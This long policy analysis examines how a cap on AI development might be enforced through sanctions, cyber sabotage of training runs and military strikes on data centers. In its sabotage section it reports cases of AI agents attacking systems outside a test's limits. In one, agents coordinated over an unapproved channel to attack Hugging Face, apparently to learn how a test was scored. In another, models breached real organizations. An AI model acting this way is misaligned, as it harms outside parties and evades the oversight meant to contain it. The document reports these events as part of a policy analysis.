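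This difference can decide whether sanctions are worth imposing after a breach of a cap. In the earlier example, a breach does the responder 100 units of harm, responding does it 5 directly, and a war would do it 1,000. If s is 34%, sanctions are worth imposing when they carry a war risk below 2.9%. If s is 4%, they are not worth imposing even with no risk of war. Pape's rate is more relevant if a government hopes to use sanctions instead of force, and the higher rate is more relevant if sanctions accompany a matching breakout or sabotage.

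Both counts focus on sanctions that governments imposed, so they miss cases where the target gave in beforehand. Daniel Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) found that many disputes ended at the threat stage, and that threats won larger concessions than imposed sanctions did. *Coercion, Information, and the Success of Sanction Threats* (2013), by Taehee Whang, Elena McLean and Douglas Kuberski, found little sign that threats worked by revealing resolve. It did find that the target's economic dependence on the threatening state was important, which supports the point about trade left to lose.

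The spread of nuclear weapons is probably the closest parallel to a breach of an AI cap. Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that American sanctions have been poor at stopping nuclear weapons programs already under way, but that since the late 1970s they have deterred states that depended on the United States from starting one. The states that went ahead mostly had little to lose from them. China has far more trade to lose than North Korea did, but it can also withstand American pressure much better than the allies Miller thinks Washington deterred. Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) argues that rivals concede less than friends do, because they expect further conflicts and fear that giving in now will weaken them later.

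Given these findings, sanctions are unlikely to deter a government that sees the breach as a matter of national survival. If the gain from success rose from 100 to 1,000 units, a guaranteed response that couldn't stop the project would have to impose a loss of more than 1,237.5 units to deter the breacher. In the earlier example, full access to American AI hardware and cloud services was worth only 150 units. Wider sanctions on trade and finance could increase the breacher's loss, but they would also hurt the countries imposing them and invite the kind of retaliation that made Washington compromise in 2025.

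Sanctions could deter small breaches. If exceeding a compute ceiling by 5% would gain the breacher 20 units and still lose it 10, a further loss of 12.5 would be enough to deter it. Cutting off the 60 units of trade left in the example would impose several times that loss. A temporary chip cutoff is also easier to justify than a missile strike or the end of the cap, and the responder can lift it when the breacher complies. Sanctions are therefore better suited to salami slicing than the more dangerous responses are.

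## Covert and cyber sabotage of AI projects

Sabotage can damage an AI project that already has its chips, while a chip cutoff does little to such a project. A state that keeps its role secret may also avoid an open confrontation. The main doubts are whether the damage would last and whether an attack that nobody admits to can deter anyone.

### What a developer can recover

Hendrycks and colleagues describe several kinds of sabotage. Insiders working for a foreign government, willingly or under duress, could tamper with a model, its training data or the factories that make its chips. Hackers could quietly degrade training so that the finished model performs poorly. A state that no longer cared about hiding its interference could disrupt a data center's cooling or power. The damage depends largely on whether the developer can restore what it lost from a saved copy.

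| Damage | What the developer loses | What recovery requires |
|---|---|---|
| Training stops | Work since the last saved copy | Restarting from that copy |
| Training goes wrong unnoticed | Work since the trouble began, and time spent finding the cause | Returning to an earlier, sound copy |
| Power or cooling fails | Time until service returns | Repairs, or moving the work elsewhere |
| Chips break | Computing power | New chips, if anyone will sell them |

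Developers save copies of a model throughout training because training can fail even without an attack. Faults in processors and memory interrupted Meta's Llama 3 training about four times a day, but the work continued. An attack that only stops training may therefore delay a project by just a few hours.

Hidden interference can cause much longer delays. Suppose a saboteur starts corrupting a 90-day training run on day 30, and the developer notices on day 60. If the developer spends ten days finding the cause and then restarts from its day-30 copy, it will finish on day 130 instead of day 90. Hendrycks and colleagues think the unpredictability of training would help hide such an attack, since results can disappoint without sabotage. But David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's assessment of MAIM, points out that developers track a model's performance meticulously during training, so they might notice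 well before the end.

A saved copy cannot replace broken chips, but an attacker would have to break many of them to cause a long delay. In the report's first example, 100,000 chips reach a cap of 10^26 operations in 29 days. Losing 11% of them would add about four days, and losing half would double the training time. Such damage would hurt China more than the United States, because China could not freely buy replacements. Even if a chip cutoff is too slow to stop a project by itself, it could therefore make sabotage more effective.

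### Stuxnet

The best-known case of sabotage by malware is Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly developed to damage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, recounts that President George W. Bush disliked his two other options, supporting an Israeli airstrike and relying on diplomacy. The operation took years to plan. The malware made the plant's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, shake themselves apart while the control room displayed old, normal readings. The plant's managers blamed human error.

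Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant in late 2009 or early 2010. That was about 11% of the 8,692 installed at the plant's peak (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010, *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*) and nearly a fifth of those running. But up to 10% of the centrifuges broke in a normal year, so Stuxnet seems to have caused a little more than a year's ordinary breakage in a few months.

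American officials estimated that the whole campaign set Iran back by 18 months to two years, but many outside experts thought this was too high. Albright and his co-authors found that Iran's production of low-enriched uranium rose during the months when the centrifuges were failing, though it stayed far below the machines' design capacity. In an update quoted in Dawn, they concluded that the attack had slowed the plant's expansion without delaying the build-up of enriched uranium. The Cato Institute notes that this stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) argues that the evidence of damage was circumstantial and that Stuxnet may even have benefited Iran.

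*Stuxnet's Secret Twin* (Langner, 2013), however, concluded from the same case that cyberweapons work. It also revealed that a subtler version of Stuxnet had infected Iranian control systems as early as 2007, so the damage may not have been limited to the 1,000 centrifuges.

The growth of the stockpile does not settle the dispute, because nobody knows how fast it would have grown without Stuxnet. But even the officials estimated only that Stuxnet delayed Iran. Iran did not agree to freeze parts of its nuclear program until negotiations in November 2013.

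A delay of 18 months would matter a great deal in AI, where Chinese models trail American ones by roughly six to nine months. But a single attack probably couldn't cause a delay that long. Iran had a limited supply of centrifuges, and a broken centrifuge, unlike a deleted model file, could not be restored from a backup.

### Delay or denial

Abecassis infers that sabotage would only delay an AI project, because of the saved copies and the variety of hardware. Different organizations run different kinds of chips at different sites, so an attack designed for one might not work on another, and operators who noticed it could turn off the power before it spread. He also reports that in two tabletop exercises about advanced AI, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides carried on more slowly. He had not seen a game in which sabotage,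 or even physical strikes, stopped AI development altogether, but he acknowledges that the sample is small.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI projects are unusually exposed because the leading ones need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in huge data centers, and security at most laboratories is "remarkably lax." *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* supports part of this, arguing that a network's structure, including how centralized it is, affects both an attacker's chances of getting in and how far the damage can spread.

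A determined state could probably get into a large AI project today, but that is not enough to stop it. A developer that trains its model in one enormous data center can still keep copies in a dozen other places. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that sabotaging the biggest projects wouldn't prevent better algorithms and chips from spreading, so developers would eventually need less hardware to reach the same level of capability. They also observe that even states with advanced cyber forces have managed few very damaging cyberattacks in wartime.

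Repeated attacks could delay a project for longer. Suppose a project needs 12 months of undisturbed work, and a rival's attacks destroy two months' worth of progress every four months. The project would finish after 20 months. The rival could prevent it from ever finishing only if each attack destroyed everything the developer had achieved since the last one. That would be hard to keep up, because the developer would repair the weakness each attack exposed.

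An eight-month delay could still be very useful to a responder that was restarting its own work. The delay is about as long as the gap between the two countries' models, so sabotage could give the responder the time it needs for a matching breakout. The delay would be less useful to a responder that intended to keep the cap and hoped its rival would give up.

Under the report's earlier figures, the responder loses 100 units from a breach, 5 from responding and 1,000 from a war. If covert sabotage has only a 20% chance of stopping the project and carries a 0.5% risk of war, on average it prevents a loss of 20 units and causes a loss of 10, so the responder should go ahead. Even a breacher certain of this response would not be deterred, because with an 80% chance of detection, the breach is still worth 74 units to it, compared with 90 if there were no response.

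Sabotage also requires preparation. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, whose work Aanonsen reviews, argues that cyber operations involve a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, so improving one tends to weaken the others. Stuxnet was intense and fairly well controlled, but it took years. In the earlier timing example, sabotage worked within a month of the government's decision. That is realistic only if the responder already has access to the rival's systems when the rival breaches the cap, so the responder would have to break in while both sides are still complying.

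Jason Healey, a specialist in cyber conflict, accepts that the trade-off exists but doubts that past operations show the limits of what states could do. He thinks states have held back because the stakes were low, and that they could attack many systems at once or repeatedly. A breach that seemed to threaten permanent domination would raise the stakes.

### AI as attacker and defender

Cyberattacks may also be getting easier because AI can do more of the work. *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says OpenAI first treated a model as "High" risk in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution. Seven months later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra in the higher "Critical" category.

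Before Astra's release, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs. Such attacks reach their victims through software they depend on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the limits of the exercise. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3% of runs, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

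Models like Astra could help a state planning sabotage by shortening the years of preparation that Stuxnet needed. But a covert operation has to hit its target and little else, and AISI's test suggests that more capable models may be harder to keep on target. Maschmeyer's trade-off between speed and control may therefore apply to AI attackers too.

The United States probably has the better cyber tools for now. OpenAI restricts Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the version it sells refuses advanced requests. American agencies could presumably obtain the unrestricted model more easily than Chinese ones. China's Kimi K3 is weaker in cybersecurity, but China may find it easier to use insiders, if Arnold is right that security at American laboratories is lax.

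The same abilities help defenders, who can use AI to find and fix weaknesses first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that a well-funded project could use so many AIs to fix flaws that even a state would struggle to break in. This would favor the breacher, which would be defending itself with a stronger model than any available to a responder that had kept to the cap. Sabotage should therefore work best early in a breach, which is also when evidence of the breach is weakest.

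A standoff based on sabotage also needs laboratory security to stay within a narrow range. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that laboratories would have to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and criminals, yet vulnerable enough for rival governments to observe and sabotage them. As criminals get better AI tools, laboratories will have to strengthen their defenses, which will also make observation and sabotage harder for foreign governments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if cyberattacks and other sabotage stopped working, only the threat of missiles would remain.

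### Secret damage and known threats

Cyberattacks are hard to use as a deterrent because a threat must be known to deter anyone, and a cyberattack works best when the target doesn't know about it. If Washington told Beijing which weakness it planned to exploit, Chinese engineers would fix it. If Washington claimed only that it could stop any Chinese project, Beijing would have no way to check. A government can test a missile in public and still use that type of missile later, but publicly testing a cyberweapon usually makes it useless.

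Stuxnet shows a drawback of secrecy. While managers at Natanz blamed human error, the attacks could not persuade Iran to enrich less uranium, because Iran didn't know it was under attack. Once Iran found out, it took steps that probably limited further damage. It also invested in its own cyber forces and by 2012 was using malware that destroyed data.

Hendrycks and Khoja would use mild early sabotage as a warning, but this works only if the rival realizes that the damage was deliberate and knows which of its activities provoked it. The attacker could privately tell the rival which breach it was responding to while publicly denying the attack, though it would lose some secrecy.

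The victim might also keep quiet, because a government that had secretly broken the cap could hardly complain about the sabotage without revealing the project. Iran had less to hide, since international inspectors visited Natanz regularly, but it still played down the damage. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said the malware had affected a limited number of centrifuges, and the head of the nuclear program claimed his staff's vigilance had prevented any harm. If both sides prefer silence, neither has to retaliate to save face.

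### Whether deterrence needs attribution

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage would discourage a developer whether or not it could identify the saboteur.

This is partly right for deterrence by denial. If three rivals each have an independent 30% chance of ruining a project, it has a 66% chance of failing, and an investor would worry about that risk whichever rival was responsible.

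A developer will comply with a cap only if complying makes it safer. If it has a 50% chance of suffering a crippling attack when it breaks the cap and a 20% chance when it complies, its reason to comply is the 30-percentage-point reduction in risk. Criminals, disgruntled employees and rivals with bad intelligence all raise the risk to a developer that complies. After an anonymous attack, the developer may conclude that it would have suffered the same damage even if it had complied. If it doesn't know who attacked, it also can't negotiate an end to the attacks, and its government may retaliate against the wrong country.

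The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, shows how easily a government could make this mistake. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI did not find until July 20, nine days after the attack began, that a swarm of its own AI agents had probably carried it out (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026).

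METR, a research organization that tests AI models, gave more details in its *Brief independent investigation* of the incident (2026). OpenAI had been running a cybersecurity test with about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring system worked.

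No government had ordered the attack, and Hugging Face had done nothing to provoke it. If the agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory during a dispute over a cap, Beijing would have had good reason to suspect Washington. American officials could truthfully have denied involvement, but a guilty government would have denied it too. A government under pressure to respond might not wait nine days, even though that is short compared with the months in the earlier timing example.

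Other accidents of this kind took longer to come to light. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during faulty security tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The incident channel the United States and China announced in September could help in such cases only after the laboratory learned what its models had done.

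### Whether the victim would retaliate with force

Sabotage is attractive partly because people expect the victim to show restraint. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested this in a survey experiment that they describe in Good Authority. Almost 1,100 Americans each read about a cyberattack, an airstrike, or a nuclear attack on critical infrastructure in the United States. The consequences also varied, from financial losses to mass casualties, so the researchers could compare reactions to different kinds of attack that did the same harm.

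In Kreps and Schneider's survey, when the scenario was an attack that killed thousands of people, 42% of respondents supported airstrikes in response to a cyberattack, 55% in response to a conventional attack and 62% in response to a nuclear one. They suggest that support may be lowest after a cyberattack because people struggle to imagine one that kills thousands, the culprit is harder to identify, and deaths from a failed power grid or water supply come days later. The respondents came from an online labor market and were reacting to hypothetical attacks, so the exact percentages matter less than the differences between them.

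Later studies suggest that this restraint has limits. Leal and Musgrave (2023) found that Americans preferred to answer a cyberattack in kind, but were willing to escalate as economic damage and deaths increased. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) showed television reports of cyber and conventional terrorism to 2,028 people in several countries, and found support for retaliation when a cyberattack caused deaths.

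Attribution may matter even more than the type of weapon. *Responding to uncertainty*, another survey experiment, concludes that covertness has the largest effect on support for retaliation. It measures covertness by how certain people are of the attacker's identity and when they learn it. Conventional attacks can also be covert, so sabotage by an insider might provoke as little anger as a cyberattack.

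Corrupting a training run kills nobody, so the public should be less eager for revenge than in any of these scenarios. An attack on a data center's power supply could provoke more anger if it also cut off power to a hospital. Attackers also can't always contain the malware they release. In 2010, Stuxnet spread from Natanz across the internet, which is how the world found out about it.

Public opinion is only one influence on a government, and these studies did not measure how Chinese leaders would react to losing their most important AI project. But past cyberattacks also suggest that the states attacked tend to show restraint. Borghard and Lonergan (2019) argue that states seldom respond to cyberattacks with physical force because the attacks usually do too little damage to justify it. The limited damage makes covert sabotage safer for the state that carries it out, but it is also part of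 why the threat of sabotage deters so little.

The record may be a poor guide to what would follow a breach. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Healey and Robert Jervis argue that cyber operations have mostly helped relieve tension since the Cold War by giving leaders a nonlethal alternative to force. They think the same operations could make war more likely in an acute crisis. A responder would probably resort to sabotage during such a crisis, when its rival already expected an attack. In the earlier example, sabotage with a 20% chance of success was worthwhile at a war risk of 0.5%, but it would not be worthwhile if the risk rose above 1.5%.

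## Military strikes on data centers

If a developer can repair sabotage faster than its rival can repeat it, the rival may consider bombing the developer's data centers. Bombs can destroy large numbers of chips, which malware rarely can. But a bombing, unlike sabotage, could not pass for a software fault, and it could kill people inside the building.

### What a strike would leave behind

A strike could wreck a data center's buildings, its chips, and the equipment that powers and cools them. The chips could be the hardest to replace, especially for China.

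The model would probably survive a strike, as it would sabotage, because the developer can keep copies elsewhere. A model with a trillion learned numbers, stored at one byte each, would fit on a one-terabyte drive.

The value of those copies depends on the stage the project has reached. A finished model can do useful work on far fewer chips than its training required, so a strike after training might achieve little. An intelligence recursion is more vulnerable, because the AI systems doing the research need chips for as long as they work. If a laboratory were running 10,000 of these systems and lost 90% of its chips, only about 1,000 could continue.

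Like export controls, strikes are more useful for enforcing a high cap than a low one. A one-gigawatt data center can run roughly 600,000 chips like Nvidia's H200. If a strike destroyed 90% of them, the time needed to reach a cap of 10^26 operations, at the speed assumed earlier, would rise from five days to 48 days. With a cap of 10^28 operations, it would rise from 16 months to 13 years.

### Burial, dispersal and air defense

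Large data centers are easy targets. They are often the size of small cities, hard to hide and extremely expensive to protect from physical attack, according to *Clouds of war* (2026), an analysis from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Their guards, fences and cameras are there to stop intruders, not military strikes.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is reconsidering the design of a planned five-gigawatt, ten-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi, one of the largest data center sites outside the United States. The first phase, a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, will cost $30 billion, and its first 200 megawatts are due to start running this year. After Iran attacked other data centers in the country, officials began planning to spread most of the later phases across several locations. They are also considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, interceptors and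 jamming equipment, six people told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times). The company leading the project says work is progressing as planned.

Spreading chips across many sites could make a low cap almost impossible to enforce by bombing. Suppose a developer divided five gigawatts of data center capacity among 25 sites and a rival destroyed 24 of them. The last site would hold about 120,000 chips, enough to reach 10^26 operations in 24 days. Some of the sites could also be in neutral countries, and UNIDIR warns that attacking data centers there could widen a war.

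Dispersing a project has drawbacks. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange data, which is harder over long distances. Oscar Delaney notes in his review of the debate over MAIM that computing power is currently very centralized, and that protecting it would take the leading country so much time and money that its rival might catch up.

Building data centers underground takes even longer. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data center takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, so a site that would take 18 months above ground would take four and a half to seven and a half years. That delay is a serious disadvantage in a race, but a smaller one under a cap, when a government may have years to prepare. Some data centers in the United States, China and Europe already occupy old mines, bunkers or caves.

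Air defenses could protect a site sooner. They would also force an attacker to use more weapons to be confident of success, and a larger attack would look more like the start of a general war.

### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran retaliated against Israel and Gulf states that host American forces. On March 1, its drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE, and soon afterwards a nearby drone strike damaged a third in Bahrain. UNIDIR describes this as the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centers.

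According to an AWS statement quoted in *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from firefighting ruined more equipment. AWS divides each region into at least three zones so that one can take over when another fails. But the attack took two of the UAE's three zones offline, interrupting computing, storage and databases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Banking, payment and ride-hailing services across the Gulf failed for more than 24 hours, Small Wars Journal reports, but there was little disruption elsewhere.

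Iran attacked again a month later, on April 1. Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center* (2026) reported that Iranian missiles started fires at the headquarters of Bahrain's leading telecom operator, which hosts AWS equipment. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai. AWS lost a second availability zone in Bahrain that month, which shut down its entire Bahrain region.

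At the time, AWS expected repairs to take several months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. On September 15, it announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Most customers had moved their work elsewhere by then, some by using backups. AWS was still repairing the other two UAE zones and planned its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

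Any response to the attacks is hard to identify because the United States and Israel were already bombing Iran. About a week later, one of their missiles hit a digital security center belonging to Sepah Bank in Tehran. Asia Society attributes this strike to the bank's alleged ties to Iran's military, so it may have been unrelated to Amazon. Iranian media then warned that American companies supplying technology to Israel's military were legitimate targets, according to the digital rights group SMEX.

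On April 3, the Revolutionary Guards released a satellite image of Stargate UAE, an unfinished AI data center. Using deterrence by punishment, they threatened to attack it if President Trump carried out his threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants.

Drones put commercial data centers out of service for more than six months, about as long as Chinese AI models trail American ones. An AI project that depended on a single site could therefore lose its lead in a similar attack. It would be less likely to lose its model, because the developer would have a strong reason to keep copies far away. The data that Amazon permanently lost had been stored nowhere else by its customers.

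The attacks provide much less evidence about how a nuclear power would react to a strike on its own soil. Neither the UAE nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons, and Iran was already at war with two countries that do. The American property it hit was also outside the United States. The situation would be very different if the United States or China attacked the other's territory in peacetime.

### Strikes on nuclear programs

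States have more experience bombing nuclear facilities than data centers. On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs.

Historians still dispute whether the raid slowed Iraq's progress toward a bomb. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had no real weapons program until the attack prompted Saddam Hussein to start one in secret. The new program had to take a slower, harder technical route, but within a decade it had brought Iraq close to being able to build a bomb. War and international inspections then ended it. Defenders of the raid stress the slower route and point out that Iraq might otherwise have had plutonium when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Both sides could be right, since the raid may have removed Iraq's easiest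 path to a bomb while making Saddam more determined to build one.

In September 2007, Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building in its eastern desert. Israel had asked President George W. Bush to bomb it, but he declined because American intelligence lacked firm evidence of a weapons program. Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, cleared the ruins and did not retaliate. There is no sign that it tried to build another reactor. This is probably the best precedent for a successful strike on a secret project, but Syria depended on North Korean help and had no second reactor.

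Iran was much better prepared, having built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain and trained many specialists. In June 2025, Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed several leading scientists, and the United States then struck Fordow and two other sites. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's main enrichment facilities. According to a leaked early American intelligence assessment, the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program by only a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. International inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

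Eight months later, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again. Just Security's *Military Objective* summarizes an analysis of the 2026 campaign that found airpower "both essential and insufficient." An AI developer could save its most valuable product even more easily, because a model can be copied in advance, while uranium has to be moved.

In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann found that some past attacks on nuclear facilities had delayed the target's program, but warned that those successes might be hard to repeat. States learn from such attacks, so a state planning to breach a cap would probably hide and disperse its AI project from the start.

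*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) found that states were more likely to attack a nuclear program, or seriously consider it, when they had fought the target country before, when the target was highly autocratic and when the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged. All three conditions hold for the United States and China, whose troops fought each other in Korea. But the study also counted attacks that governments only considered, and its targets did not yet have nuclear weapons. It therefore helps explain why a government might discuss a strike on an AI project, but not whether it would order one against a nuclear power.

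### Why the United States did not bomb China's nuclear program

American leaders discussed a strike on China before it had nuclear weapons. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstruct the debate in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). President Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be a grave danger, and his military advisers drew up options ranging from a blockade to bombing. In July 1963, he asked his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese program or accept American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

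The case for a strike weakened the following year. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that bombing the known facilities would delay China by perhaps four or five years at best. American intelligence might have missed some, and China could rebuild in better-hidden places. He also thought a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political and military consequences of an attack.

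In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, preferring to let China test a bomb. They remained open to acting with the Soviets, but Moscow again showed no interest. China tested its first bomb on October 16. The test surprised American analysts, who had expected it later and thought the bomb would use plutonium rather than uranium.

The advisers weighed the same factors as the responder in the earlier game. They doubted that a strike would succeed (s), had come to see the harm from a Chinese bomb (H) as tolerable, and took the risk of war seriously. Better intelligence would have made success more likely, but it might not have changed the decision if they still thought the United States could live with a Chinese bomb.

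A government might see an AI breach as a greater threat than China's first nuclear bomb was to the United States in 1964. That bomb could not disarm the United States, whereas advocates of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) fear that superintelligence could give one state lasting dominance. But an attack on China would be far more dangerous now than in 1964, because China has a nuclear arsenal.

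### The CNAS proposal

*Superpowers and AGI*, a study by former White House official Jacob Stokes, was published by the American think tank CNAS in August 2026. It recommends a scenario exercise in which American officials would work out at what point and how they might try to block a Chinese AGI project. Discussing the study, Stokes said American agencies should examine such scenarios, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*.

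Stokes would consider infiltration or cyberattack first, partly because China might not retaliate on a large scale. He ranks kinetic attack last because it "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk," as quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. He says that conventional weapons can destroy data centers, but that bombing them would cross a threshold the United States and China have never crossed. Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news report, criticizes the study for not considering how China would respond.

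TechRadar argued that an attack would amount to a declaration of war. It asked whether China would have an equal right to bomb American data centers, and how anyone would verify that China had AGI. It also claimed that Iran's strikes on AWS data centers had taken American warfighting capabilities offline, but UNIDIR found no public information showing that those data centers contributed to military operations.

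China's state-run press was harsher. Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers?* compared the idea to terrorism, stressed that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and warned that CNAS's links to government could turn the proposal into official policy. An editorial doesn't show what Chinese leaders believe, but they may decide to protect their data centers now, which would make a later strike less effective.

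The study contains a strong argument against striking. Stokes writes that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence, and might fail. If he is right, the United States would often have time to respond to a Chinese breakthrough in other ways. His proposed exercise would still be useful, since officials who had already thought through the consequences would be less likely to order a strike in a panic.

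Delaney also finds it hard to imagine governments taking such a step. His list of possible Chinese attacks on American AI runs from cyberattacks to high-altitude nuclear explosions, with conventional missile strikes in the middle. He estimates that if China expected American superintelligence to disempower it, there is about a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through some such attack. He thinks China would be much less likely to use missiles than cyberattacks, because missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside current norms.

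### Whether a strike would be legal

The United Nations Charter generally forbids states from using force against one another. Article 51 preserves a right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs." Many lawyers accept that a state may also act before an attack, but only when the attack is imminent. The traditional test, which dates from a nineteenth-century dispute between the United States and Britain, requires a need for self-defense that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation."

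Training an AI model above an agreed limit would hardly meet that test. It is not an armed attack, and any attack the model made possible might be years away or never happen. In 2002, the Bush administration claimed a broader right to act against emerging threats, but most governments have not accepted it. After the Osirak raid, the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn Israel.

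Some proposals would broaden the right of self-defense. *Article XII* of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty, which would ban superintelligence, argues that the speed and scale of the danger may require pre-emptive action in self-defense. This might persuade the treaty's members, but they can't change the UN Charter for everyone else. The legal case for a strike would be strongest against a member that had agreed to the use of force, but even that member might withdraw its consent just before the strike.

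If a strike began a war, a separate body of law, the law of armed conflict, would govern the choice of targets. It applies equally to both sides, regardless of which started the war. It forbids attacks on civilian objects, so a data center is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A commander in doubt should normally treat the data center as civilian.

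Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies these rules to Iran's strikes. A data center that runs military AI or stores intelligence for an operation can be a lawful target. It does not become one just because its owner has a contract with the armed forces or because someone once trained a military model there. Iranian state television said Iran had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting its enemies, but an attacker has to establish that role beforehand. There was no public evidence that any military had used the three sites. If no military had used them or was almost certain to, the attacks were unlawful.

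This would be a serious obstacle to bombing a civilian laboratory for breaching a cap. The responder might argue that the model was meant for military use, but would need good evidence. A fear that the model might one day give its owner dominance would be too speculative. The case would be easier to make if the armed forces ran the project or were already using the model to plan operations.

Many large data centers serve both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel treat such a building as a single military target, so they do not count damage to its civilian servers when deciding whether an attack would cause excessive harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks an attacker must count that damage and take feasible steps to reduce it. Under either view, the attacker must consider foreseeable deaths and injuries outside the building, such as those caused by hospitals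 losing critical services. Mere inconvenience, such as a banking app that stops working, does not count.

The Red Cross view could also require the responder to use a cyberattack instead of a missile if the cyberattack would achieve the same result with less harm to civilians. A responder whose sabotage had already failed could more easily argue that it had no such alternative.

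## Whether threats hold when carrying them out risks war

Even a lawful attack on a data center could start a war, because the United States and China can both hit back. Before threatening to sabotage or bomb a project that breaks the cap, a government has to consider how the breacher would respond, and the breacher has a strong incentive to make the government fear that response.

### Counter-retaliation

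Wildeford and his co-author, Oscar Delaney, regard this as the biggest problem with the credibility of MAIM. A rival can threaten to disable an AI project, but the project's owner can threaten to retaliate. Chinese leaders considering a cyberattack on an American project would have to weigh the danger of American domination against the danger of nuclear war, and they might prefer to risk domination. A missile strike would probably be even riskier.

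To show that the nuclear danger is real, the two cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's public statement of nuclear policy. They read it as a warning that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The review reserved nuclear weapons for "extreme circumstances," which "could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks." Its examples were attacks on civilians or infrastructure, and attacks on nuclear forces or the systems that control them and warn of an attack. But the passage neither mentioned cyberattacks nor excluded them.

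The Biden administration's 2022 review sounded more restrained, saying that the fundamental role of nuclear weapons was to deter nuclear attack but that they also had to deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks." Neither review says whether disabling an AI project would count. A nuclear response to a corrupted training run, which kills nobody, is hard to believe, though one is easier to imagine after missiles have landed on American soil.

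China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. If it kept that promise, it would not answer a conventional attack on its data centers with nuclear weapons. But American planners could not count on this if Chinese leaders thought their government's survival was at stake.

The breacher's threat, like the responder's, is credible only if the breacher would still choose to carry it out when the time came. Retaliating after its data center is destroyed won't bring back the chips, and a wider war could harm it far more than losing the project. The introduction to the collection by Kreps and colleagues notes that credible threats of retaliation are especially hard to make against limited or deniable attacks.

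Sabotaging the responder's own AI projects, though, is one form of counter-retaliation that does benefit the breacher. Suppose the breacher is eight months ahead and loses eight months to sabotage. If it sets the responder back by eight months in return, it regains its lead. Retaliating this way also gives the responder a reason not to attack again, which matters because a single act of sabotage rarely stops a project for long.

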